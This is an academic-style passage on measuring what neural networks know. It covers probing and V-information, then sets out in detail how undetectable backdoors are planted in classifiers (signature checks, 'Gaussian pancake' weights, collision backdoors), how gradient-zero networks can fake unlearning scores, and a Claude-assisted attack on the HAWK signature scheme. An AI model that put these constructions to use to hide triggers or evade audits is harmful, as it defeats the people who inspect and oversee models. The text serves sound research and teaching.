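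Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used V-information to answer Pimentel and colleagues. A language model's processing of a sentence is useful even though it adds no Shannon information, because it puts properties of the sentence into a form that simple rules can use. They concluded that probing should not try to estimate mutual information. A probe from the family V estimates V-information, and one layer can hold more of that than another.

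They also extended the measure to cases in which the predictor already has something else, B, to go on:

> I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

This is close to the cost-based definition's requirement that getting a fact from the network must take clearly less work than learning it without the network. In the earlier example, where a network stores the prime factors of a public number, B is the number, Y the factors and R the activations. For an ordinary elicitor, H_V(Y | B) is large and H_V(Y | B, R) is zero, while for an unbounded one both are zero.

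The extension changed some results about real models. ELMo, an older language model, has two layers above an input layer that treats each word separately. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the input layer's score on parts of speech from each later layer's score, the first layer came out at 0.20 bits and the second at 0.16. When they gave the probe the input layer together with each later layer, so that a later layer wasn't penalized for omitting what the input already contained, the results were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent loss of grammatical information was a loss of information about the word's identity.

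### Two coins

Two neurons are enough for a weak and a strong probe to disagree. Anna and Ben each toss a fair coin. A network sets one neuron to +1 if Anna's coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails, and sets a second neuron the same way for Ben's coin. Each probe is used to determine whether the two results differ, which is their *exclusive or* (xor).

| Anna's neuron | Ben's neuron | Do the coins differ? | Product of the neurons |
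|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | No | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | Yes | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | +1 |

The two neurons together determine the answer, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it, though either neuron alone carries none. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses this as its standard example of information that exists only in a combination.

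A linear probe reads both neurons but can't extract any information about whether the coins differ. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and treats the result as the logarithm of the odds that they differ. For any weights, the product of the odds for the two matching rows equals the product for the two differing rows, because the log odds in each pair add up to 2b. Suppose the probe correctly assigns odds of 3 to 1 that the coins differ in each of the differing rows, and odds of 3 to 1 that they match when both are heads. Then it must wrongly assign odds of 27 to 1 that they differ when both are tails. Its loss is 0.4 bits in three of the rows and 4.8 bits in the fourth, an average of 1.5. Assigning even odds to every row gives a loss of only one bit. No choice of weights gives a lower average loss, so I_V = 0 when V is the set of linear probes.

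The result also depends on the choice of score. The same probe is right 75% of the time, so a researcher who measured accuracy would conclude that a linear probe can extract some information from the activations after all.

A stronger probe can multiply the two neurons before it computes its weighted sum. The product is −1 exactly when the coins differ, so by giving it a large enough weight, the probe can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes. For this slightly larger family of probes, I_V is one bit. The network could also multiply the neurons itself and store the product in a third neuron in the next layer. A linear probe would then extract nothing from the earlier layer and one bit from the later one, although the later layer has no new Shannon information.

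The network may never use that third neuron. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives a calculation in which two systems carry the same one bit of V-information, but one never makes an error in its task and the other is wrong half the time. V-information measures what someone could extract from a system, so it belongs with the cost-based definition. A use-based definition would also have to examine what the system does with the information.

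### A secret parity

V-information leaves out the work of finding the right rule. If Anna used one key for thousands of messages, the family of all polynomial-time rules would include "decrypt with Anna's key". V-information is defined by the best rule in the family, so every message would count as readable, even though Ben has no feasible way to identify that rule. To measure what Ben can read, V has to be limited to rules he could find.

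*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures some of the work of extracting information from activations. In its setup, one person has the activations and labels, and another has only the activations. The first must send the labels to the second in as few bits as possible, including the bits needed to convey the probe. A probe that needs many examples to reach high accuracy therefore scores worse than one that needs few. The number of examples a probe needs is only part of the work, though, and it also depends on how the elicitor looks for the rule.

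Suppose a layer has n neurons that are each 0 or 1 at random, and we choose a secret subset of them. The fact to extract is whether the number of ones in the subset is odd, which computer scientists call the *parity* of the subset. The xor of two coins is the case where n is two and the subset contains both neurons. The elicitor sees many examples of the n activations, each with the correct answer, and has to find the subset.

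Gaussian elimination, the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations, solves this in about n³ steps. Suppose n is 3 and the examples are 110 with the answer "odd", 011 with "odd" and 111 with "even". We can add examples position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, and add their answers the same way, counting odd as 1 and even as 0. Adding the first and third examples gives 001 with the answer 1, so the third neuron is in the subset. Adding the second and third gives 100 with the answer 1, so the first neuron is in it too. Adding 100 to the first example gives 010 with the answer 0, so the second neuron is not. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes Gaussian elimination as the standard method and notes that a number of examples proportional to n is enough. With n + 10 random examples, the probability of identifying the subset is above 99.9%.

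Most probes learn by gradient descent instead, adjusting their weights in small steps that reduce the average loss. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer on random parities. The layer had ten times as many units as there were input bits, more than enough to compute any parity. With around 30 bits, the network still did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. A researcher who used this network as a probe would report that the 30 neurons do not encode the fact, even though a colleague could recover it perfectly from 40 examples with some algebra.

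The gradient carries almost no information about the secret subset. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and their parities are uncorrelated over random inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, as the secret subset varies, the variance of the gradient is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G limits how strongly the network's output can respond to its weights. With 30 bits, the gradient typically differs between subsets by at most about G/33,000. To detect so small a difference, the learner would have to average about a billion random examples. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

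The difficulty comes from averaging. In the *statistical query* model, a learner can only ask for averages over all the examples, such as how often the answer is "odd" when the first neuron is on. Each reply may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. A single query can correlate by more than τ with at most 1/τ² different parities, so each unhelpful reply rules out at most that many. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore puts the number of queries needed for n neurons at roughly 2ⁿτ². For 100 neurons and a tolerance of one in a thousand, this is about 10²⁴.

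The search is much easier if the elicitor knows that the subset is small. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that grows as nᵏ for subsets of k neurons among n, which is a few hundred for pairs among 30.

Neural networks can still learn parities by gradient descent under some conditions. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, found that gradient descent on the full data or on large batches, with a modest amount of noise in the gradients, cannot learn random parities in polynomial time from any starting weights. Updating on one example at a time can, if the network and its starting weights are designed for the purpose. The designer doesn't need to know the secret subset, because the weights can be set up so that training imitates Gaussian elimination or any other efficient learning method. A probe trained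 in the usual way would not start from such weights.

So far Gaussian elimination looks like the stronger method, but a few wrong answers among the examples reverse this. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that if each answer is wrong with probability η, the sum of s answers is right with probability

> ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

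Elimination treats every answer as exact, so it will usually return the wrong subset when a quarter of the answers are wrong. On 30 neurons it typically has to add up about 15 answers, and a sum of 15 is right only 50.0015% of the time. Averaging works well despite this kind of noise. If the secret subset contains just one neuron, the noisy answer matches that neuron three quarters of the time and each of the others half the time, so a few hundred examples are enough to identify it by counting.

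Neither method is therefore stronger in general. Elimination finds the large subset from clean examples, and averaging finds the single neuron from noisy ones. An elicitor with both methods can extract more than an elicitor with only one. But if one elicitor has only elimination and another has only averaging, each can extract a fact that the other can't, even with the same computer and budget. Elicitors therefore don't all fit on one scale from weak to strong.

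### Structure and noise

V-information requires somebody to specify both a question Y and a family V. Finzi and colleagues, whose work on pseudorandom generators came up earlier, measure what a bounded observer can find in data without choosing a question first. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. For each program they add its length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits that the data still need after one uses its predictions. The program P* with the smallest total gives two quantities:

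> S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

The length of the program, S_T, is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can find. The remainder, H_T, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which looks like noise to that observer. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer without the seed, a million bits from a pseudorandom generator have close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Giving both quantities is more informative than saying that the observer finds nothing, because together they distinguish data that are too simple to teach anything from data that look random.

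The researchers illustrate the difference with rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change at every step according to their neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. Under one update rule, the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little structure or noise to measure. Under another, they made no progress, and everything counted as noise. Under a third, they kept improving slowly as they used more computing power, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are short, deterministic programs, so an observer with unlimited computing power who knew the rule and the starting row would learn nothing new from the final row.

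An observer with less computing power can sometimes learn more structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a similar system on a grid, small patterns called gliders travel across the board. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell and does not need the concept of a glider. An observer without enough power to run the simulation does better by learning which kinds of objects there are and how they move, so it may end up with a longer and richer program than the unlimited observer.

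To measure how much a network absorbs from its training data, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run, using nearly the same sum that Donoway and colleagues use for excess description length. This estimate is rough, and a more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a low-compute signal for training a network directly.

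In *Computational relative entropy*, Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2025) start with the problem of telling two sources apart. A test must almost always recognise samples from the first source, and the question is how quickly its chance of mistaking the second source for the first falls as it sees more samples. For the generator with a 10-bit seed and 20-bit outputs, checking each string against the list of possible outputs cuts that chance by a factor of 1,024, or ten bits, per string. This rate is the ordinary relative entropy. Meyer and colleagues define a version for quantum states that allows only tests using polynomially many samples and computing steps. Under this limit, the rate is practically zero for a generator with a long seed that is secure against quantum computers, although an unbounded test would still do very well.

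From this they derive a computational entropy, the best rate at which efficient procedures can compress a source. Andrew Yao proposed a classical version of this idea decades earlier. The new theory keeps computational counterparts of several standard theorems about information, and it gives equivalent values to any two sources that no efficient test can tell apart. It allows every efficient rule, so it doesn't need a list of particular ones, but it cannot distinguish a linear probe from a probe that multiplies, because both are efficient.

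Researchers who use V-information still have to choose a family of decoding rules. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes but declined to call any family correct, and wrote that the reasons for choosing one must come from outside the theory. Others have argued for simple probes, for complex ones, for a range of sizes, and for rules built from the network's own weights. Once researchers fix the family, the question and the distribution of cases, the amount of information is a definite number that anyone can check. For the two coins, it is zero bits with linear probes and one bit with a probe that can do a single multiplication, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either number as the amount the network knows.

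## A backdoor built from digital signatures

The encrypted sentence in the locked file does not affect the journeys the network plans. A network can also contain a secret that changes its output, but only when somebody sends it the right input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and approves or rejects the loan.

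The bank tests the finished classifier on applications it withheld from Snoogle, and the results are good. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor and sells a "profile-cleaning" service. Paying customers learn how to change a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier is certain to approve the loan.

### Defining an undetectable backdoor

An honest training procedure, called Train, takes data and returns a classifier h, which outputs +1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject". A backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces Train and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the *backdoor key* bk. The other, Activate, uses the key to turn any application x into a very similar one that gets the opposite decision:

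> h̃(Activate(x; bk)) = −h̃(x)

The altered application is a *trigger*. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no polynomial-time test A can tell the two classifiers apart by sending inputs and looking at the outputs, so that the difference

> | Pr[A outputs 1 when querying h] − Pr[A outputs 1 when querying h̃] |

is negligible. This is the same computational indistinguishability as before, with classifiers in place of strings. It guarantees that h̃ is about as accurate as h, because measuring accuracy is one of the tests. A stronger, white-box version of the definition also lets the test read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues met that standard too, but with a different construction and only for some simple networks.

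### Signing and checking

The construction that works for every classifier relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret *signing key* to produce signatures and publishes a *verification key* that anyone can use to check them. In the small RSA example with the public number 33, the signer signs the message 4 by raising it to the power of the private exponent, 7. The result is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 33, and this remainder is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power of the public exponent, 3. The result is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33, matching the original message.

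This bare version is too weak. Someone without the signing key could pick 2 as a signature, cube it and get 8, which makes 2 a valid signature of the message 8. A forger can't choose the message this way, but someone looking for an input that sets off a backdoor doesn't need to. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require that nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce any new valid pair of message and signature, even after getting signatures on many messages they chose.

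Such schemes exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography would be impossible without them.

### Why the bank's tests find nothing

Snoogle's classifier treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. It contains the verification key and behaves as follows:

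> h̃(x) = the decision Snoogle chose, if x contains a valid signature
>
> h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

The backdoor key is the signing key, with which Snoogle can sign any customer's application.

The two classifiers give the same output unless somebody sends an application with a valid signature. A test's chance of telling them apart is therefore limited by its chance of finding one:

> advantage of A ≤ Pr[A sends a validly signed application]

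Any efficient test with a noticeable advantage would also be an efficient way to forge signatures, which the scheme is assumed to prevent. If a random guess at a signature has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, someone making a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding a valid one. The argument covers every feasible method, including any that are cleverer than guessing.

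The theorem applies to any training procedure, including one that produces perfectly robust classifiers, where no small change to an application can flip the decision. After Snoogle adds its backdoor, every application has a nearly identical one that gets the opposite decision. Even with as many queries as it could feasibly make, the bank cannot determine which of these two classifiers it bought.

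Reading the weights does not help anyone find a trigger either. The weights contain the verification key, but signature schemes are designed to stay secure when everybody knows that key. A reader may discover that the classifier checks signatures and still be unable to find an application on which h̃ and h differ.

### What the network knows about its triggers

The question of whether the network "knows about" the backdoor covers three separate facts: that the classifier contains a signature check, what happens when the check succeeds, and which applications make it succeed. The table gives the elicitation cost of each fact for a loan officer who can only submit applications, an auditor who can read the weights, and Snoogle.

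| Question | Loan officer | Auditor | Snoogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier contain a signature check? | Infeasible | Some reading of the weights | One signed application |
| What happens when the check succeeds? | Infeasible | A few runs on an altered copy | One signed application |
| Does this particular application trigger it? | Two queries, with some doubt | One run of the check | One run of the check |
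| Can you produce an application that triggers it? | Infeasible | Infeasible | A fraction of a second |

The auditor's first task is easy because Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to disguise the check. Kim told Quanta Magazine, in *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, that the check might simply be a piece of Python code attached to the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also describes it as easy to discover by inspection.

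Once the auditor finds the check, they can force its result to "valid" in a copy of the classifier and see that the copy approves the loans. They can also remove the backdoor by deleting the check, without having to find a trigger.

The auditor can tell whether a given application is a trigger by running the check. The loan officer can submit the application, change its last digits and submit it again, but a different decision might only mean that the application was borderline. To count as reliable, a person's answers must be right for signed applications as well as unsigned ones, since someone who always answered "no" would otherwise do almost perfectly without the network.

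Producing a trigger is harder than recognizing one. A locksmith who takes apart an ordinary door lock can measure the pins and cut a key that fits. A signature check is like a lock that one can take apart and understand completely without learning how to cut the key. The weights determine which applications are triggers, and an unbounded elicitor could try possible signatures until one passed. For the auditor, the network knows whether any given application is a trigger but does not know an example of one.

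The network doesn't know an example for Snoogle, because Snoogle can sign applications without it, so the second clause of the cost-based definition fails. The locked file knew the name of the town for Anna because she needed the file as well as her key, which doesn't contain the word "Dover". If we set aside what Snoogle already knows, as we did for Carla, it has no signing key and is in the same position as the auditor. As long as the signature scheme is secure, there is no bounded elicitor for whom this network knows how to make a trigger.

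The use-based definition gives a similar answer, but the answer depends on what the network's task is. If the task is to approve Snoogle's customers, the network relies on whether an application carries a valid signature, so it knows whether the signature is valid. But if the task is to judge loans for the bank, the signature check contributes nothing. The network doesn't know how to make a signature in either case, because no part of its computation makes one or depends on the ability to make one. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of backdoor to language models, where even someone who can read every weight cannot trigger it.

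### Whether buying triggers helps

Suppose a hundred of Snoogle's customers pool their cleaned applications and try to work out how to clean a friend's. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the examples won't help, and call such a backdoor *non-replicable*.

The definition of non-replicability compares a buyer, who can have Snoogle clean as many applications as the buyer likes, with an outsider, who has only the classifier. Each tries to find two similar applications that get opposite decisions, and the buyer may not reuse a trigger from Snoogle. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every feasible method a buyer might use, an outsider has a feasible method that succeeds almost as often. The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have weak spots where a tiny change flips the decision even without a backdoor, and a buyer who finds one of those has not learned it from Snoogle.

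The signature backdoor passes because the outsider can do as well as the buyer without seeing any of Snoogle's triggers. The outsider generates a new pair of keys and, in a copy of the classifier, replaces Snoogle's verification key with the new one. The outsider can then sign any number of applications and run the buyer's method on them. The method can't produce a newly signed application, because that would require forging a signature. If it still finds two similar applications with opposite decisions, they must exploit a weak spot that was already in the classifier, so they also work on Snoogle's version.

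Whereas 40 labelled examples were enough to reveal the whole rule of the secret parity, seeing a thousand triggers, which are also side information, doesn't make the next one any easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler backdoor that lacks this property. It uses an ordinary checksum instead of a signature, so anyone who reads the network, or sees enough of its triggers, can learn to make more.

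*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes legitimate uses for the gap between recognising a signature and producing one. The owner of a network can show that a rival has copied it by producing triggers that work on the rival's version. A network can also be set up to give its real answers only to users who can sign their requests.

### Fine-tuning that changes nothing

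Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of the signature backdoor would survive if the bank fine-tuned the classifier on new loans. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. None of the new applications contains a valid signature, so the signature check fails on all of them, and small changes to the check's weights typically don't affect the output. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged.

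They also proved something much more general. Any network N has a counterpart N′ that computes exactly the same function, is larger by at most a constant factor, and has one extra layer. For the weights w of N′ and every loss function ℓ,

> ∇ℓ(w) = 0

Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient from the weights, so N′ does not change after any number of steps, whatever the training data. The extra size provides redundancy, so a small change to any single weight does not affect the output. Building N′ takes time proportional to the size of N.

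This is a problem for any definition that measures knowledge in fine-tuning steps. Researchers use such measures to study *unlearning*, in which they train a model to stop producing certain information. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines "relearn time" as the number of passes through the removed data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy on that data. A short relearn time suggests much of the information is still in the model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related measure and an unlearning method that tries to make relearning as slow as possible.

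Suppose a company has made a model N unlearn a list of phone numbers, but ten steps of fine-tuning bring them back. If a model knows whatever a hundred steps of fine-tuning can recover, N still knows the numbers. The company now converts N into N′, which gives the same output as N for every input. No amount of gradient descent will recover the numbers from N′, so by this definition N′ does not know them. The company would get a perfect score on a test that measures unlearning by how slowly a model relearns, even though it had removed nothing.

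The excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues has a similar limitation when considered alone. The loss of N′ never improves, so the EDL is zero on average, as it is for coin-flip labels. Here the zero means only that gradient descent put no information into the model.

The cost-based definition can avoid the problem if it doesn't tie the elicitor to one method. Someone who can read the weights of N′ could strip out the redundancy, recover N and fine-tune it. Extracting the phone numbers from N′ would then take slightly more work than extracting them from N, whereas fine-tuning N′ directly would take infinitely many steps, compared with ten for N.

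The theorem describes a worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues state it for all networks, but they write out the proof for units that output only 0 or 1, whose gradients are already zero almost everywhere. The models people fine-tune have units with graded outputs, and usually nobody has redesigned them to resist training. For ordinary unlearned models, counting fine-tuning steps seems to work fairly well. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible the supposedly forgotten knowledge was before any relearning, and found that models with higher scores needed substantially fewer steps to recover it (a rank correlation of −0.70).

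### HAWK

The amount of computation needed to produce a trigger depends on the signature scheme, and it can fall after Snoogle has handed over the network. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine schemes in the third round of a competition for signatures that would remain secure against quantum computers, run by the US standards agency NIST. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's signing key. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

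HAWK's public key describes a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, disguised so that its simple shape is hard to recognise. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could mount an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently until Claude found one. For HAWK-512, the medium-sized version, recovering the key can now be done by repeatedly finding the shortest distance between grid points in 257 dimensions. The number of repetitions grows only polynomially with the size of the key.

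| Version | Estimated operations before the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic gives the figures for the smallest version, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the figures for the larger versions. Straznickas and Weis's program recovers a HAWK-256 signing key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

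Nobody had deployed HAWK, but suppose Snoogle had used HAWK-256 for its backdoor in 2025. An auditor could have found the check and copied the verification key from the weights. By the old estimate, recovering the signing key would then have taken about 28,000 years on the same server, 67 million times as much work as with the new attack. The auditor can now recover the key in an afternoon and make as many triggers as Snoogle can. If what the network knows is what the auditor can extract with one day on that server, then the network didn't know how to make a trigger in 2025 and does now, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

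The attack doesn't help the loan officer, because it starts from the verification key, which is in weights the officer can't read. Extraction also became easier at different times for different elicitors. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, so for some weeks both groups could have extracted a trigger that other auditors could not.

If Snoogle had chosen HAWK-512, the attack would have made the auditor's task about four trillion times easier, but it would still take 2¹⁰⁸ operations, far more than anyone can perform. The attack also takes exponential time, so recovering the key remains infeasible by the polynomial-time standard.

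The designers have since withdrawn HAWK from the competition, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records. Daan van Gent, whose earlier work the attack builds on, thought only one modest step had been missing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that a human reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete with other schemes.

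The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't depend on HAWK, since it needs only one secure signature scheme. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that ML-DSA, a lattice scheme standardised by NIST, remains secure even against a newer quantum attack that Claude found on related problems. Snoogle could use ML-DSA or longer HAWK keys in its next classifier, but it can't replace the verification key in a file that the bank already has.

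## Backdoors that cannot be found even with every weight in view

The bank's auditor found Snoogle's signature check by reading the weights, because the check was extra machinery that an honest classifier would not have. Snoogle could try to obfuscate that machinery. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to plant a backdoor without adding any. In their method, Snoogle runs exactly the training procedure the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from.

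The aim is a *white-box undetectable* backdoor, meaning no feasible test can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, even given every weight and all the training data.

### A classifier made of random waves

The construction works for a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. A loan application x is a list of d numbers. Each of the network's m hidden units computes a weighted sum of these numbers, written ⟨g, x⟩, adds a shift b, and takes a cosine. The training procedure draws the weights g from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and the shift from between 0 and 1, and it never changes them afterwards. It trains only the final weights w, which combine the cosines into a decision:

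> h(x) = sgn( w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)) )

Here sgn gives +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one.

Suppose that ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 for one unit. The cosine of 2π × 0.1 is 0.81. Snoogle's backdoor key is a list of numbers s, and for this unit ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5. Adding s to the application raises the sum to 3.6, and the cosine of 2π × 3.6 is −0.81. Another unit's sum might rise by 0.5 or fall by 7.5, but every cosine changes sign as long as each change is a whole number plus a half. The total then changes sign, whatever final weights training produced, so the classifier reverses its decision.

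Ordinary random weights don't behave like this, so Snoogle chooses s first and then draws weights for which ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. One simple way is to draw ordinary Gaussian lists and throw away the ones that don't fit. Along the direction of s, the surviving lists lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In directions at right angles to s, the weights look ordinary. The key can also leave most of the application unchanged. Of 10,000 input numbers, it might change 100 by about 2 each.

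The layers are obvious to anyone who knows the direction, but an auditor who doesn't has exponentially many directions to check. Averages hardly narrow the search, because layers this close together have almost the same mean and spread as a smooth bell curve. Gradient descent failed to find the secret parity for a similar reason. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary scientific Python libraries, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models.

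A cleverer test might still succeed where theirs failed. Goldwasser and colleagues, however, proved that no feasible test can detect the backdoors they construct, assuming that a certain lattice problem is hard.

### Short vectors and noisy equations

A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding and subtracting whole multiples of a few basis vectors. Take the vectors (14, 7) and (9, 4). Twice the first minus three times the second is (1, 2), the shortest nonzero vector in this lattice, which is hard to see from the basis vectors alone. A little arithmetic is enough to find it in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows a fast way to find even a nearly shortest vector in an arbitrary lattice. Cryptographers believe the problem would be hard for quantum computers too.

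Oded Regev introduced *learning with errors*, a problem that connects lattices with equations. Somebody picks secret numbers, say 3 and 5, and computes a sum such as 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. They keep only the remainder after division by 17, which is 9, and add a small error to get 10. They publish the multipliers 2 and 4 with the result 10, then repeat this with many other multipliers. The task is to recover the secret numbers, or merely to tell the published results from random numbers. Gaussian elimination would solve the problem if there were no errors, but the errors make it fail, as they did with the noisy parities.

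In the continuous version, the secret is a direction s of length 1. Each sample consists of a Gaussian list y and a number

> z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where γ is a large constant, e is a small error, and "mod 1" keeps only the distance above the nearest whole number below. The task is to tell these samples from ones in which z is simply a random number between 0 and 1. If one keeps only the lists y whose z is close to ½, those lists are the pancakes, and γs is Snoogle's key.

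In 2021, Joan Bruna, Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved that an efficient method for this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in every lattice. Goldwasser and colleagues completed the argument by showing that anyone given hidden weights of unknown origin can train the final layer on top of them. The resulting classifier is honest if the weights are honest and backdoored if they came from pancakes, so a test that could distinguish the classifiers could also distinguish the weights.

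An elicitor with unlimited computation could search every direction for one along which the weights line up in layers. Weights without a backdoor almost never line up this way, because there are more units than input numbers, so finding the layers would prove that somebody had planted them. The weights therefore determine the secret, as in the locked file.

### A key with no advantage

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature backdoor, whose secret stayed hidden even from customers who had seen a thousand triggers. It always changes an input x to x + s, so a customer can subtract a single application from its "cleaned" version to find s, then start a rival service.

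An outsider without the key can efficiently find better *adversarial examples* for this classifier (small changes to an input that reverse its decision) than the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had thought the key gave an advantage, because the general arguments they cite guarantee adversarial examples only much farther from the original input.

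A rough calculation makes the observation plausible. Changing x by a distance of 1, in any direction chosen without looking at the weights, shifts each unit's sum by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. That shift is typically a large part of the cosine's period, or more, so the cosines before and after are practically unrelated. Unless the training data happened to link the two points, the new decision is close to a coin toss, and a few attempts will reverse the original one. The key that changes 100 numbers by about 2 each moves x a distance of about 20.

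Unlike outsiders, Snoogle still has a single list of numbers that works on every application without trial and error. But that secret direction isn't much use to somebody who only wants a loan, however well it is hidden in the network.

### Distant inputs with nearly the same output

Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor by how much more its holder can do than anyone else can. They also consider the opposite weakness, where a large change to the input barely changes the output.

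Suppose a clothing shop uses a network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers and gives similar garments similar lists. Two different photographs *collide* if their lists are almost identical. Someone who could produce collisions at will could make the system treat an altered photograph as the original.

The result applies to networks of the form M(x) = g(Ax) that meet three conditions:

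- The first layer, A, multiplies the n input numbers by a fixed table of Gaussian random weights and gives a shorter list of m numbers. Training never changes this layer. Such layers have ordinary uses, because random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs.
- The remaining layers, g, can be anything that neither shrinks nor stretches distances too much, so that α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for some positive α and β. This ensures that collisions can arise only in the first layer.
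- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Without the last condition, anyone could find collisions. A has more columns than rows, so solving simultaneous equations gives a nonzero list v for which Av = 0, and x and x + v have the same output. But v will usually contain fractions, so x + v won't be a valid input if every pixel has to be a whole number.

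Restricting the inputs to whole numbers produces a balancing puzzle. Given a row of weights, such as 1.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the task is to put a plus or a minus in front of each so that the total is as close to zero as possible. The best choice here is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.1. With n weights there are 2ⁿ choices, and some of them will probably come extremely close to zero, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The puzzle is harder in the network, because one choice of signs has to balance all m rows at once.

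A random choice brings a single row within κ√n of zero with probability roughly κ, and all m rows with probability roughly κᵐ. There are 2ⁿ choices, so at least one is likely to succeed as long as κ is not much below 2^(−n/m). For a photograph with a million pixels and a first layer that compresses it to 10,000 numbers, that bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The best known polynomial-time method only gets κ down to about √(m/n), which is a tenth in this example. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on proofs that doing much better is infeasible if the worst cases of certain lattice problems are hard.

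### Choosing the answer first

Snoogle can solve the puzzle by picking the signs before the weights. Suppose it picks + + − −. With the weights above, the total is 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.5. Lowering the first two weights by 0.125 and raising the other two by 0.125 brings the total to zero, though the actual procedure aims for a tiny random total. In a row of a million weights, the adjustment is typically about a thousandth per weight. Snoogle adjusts every row this way, using the same signs, and trains the remaining layers as usual.

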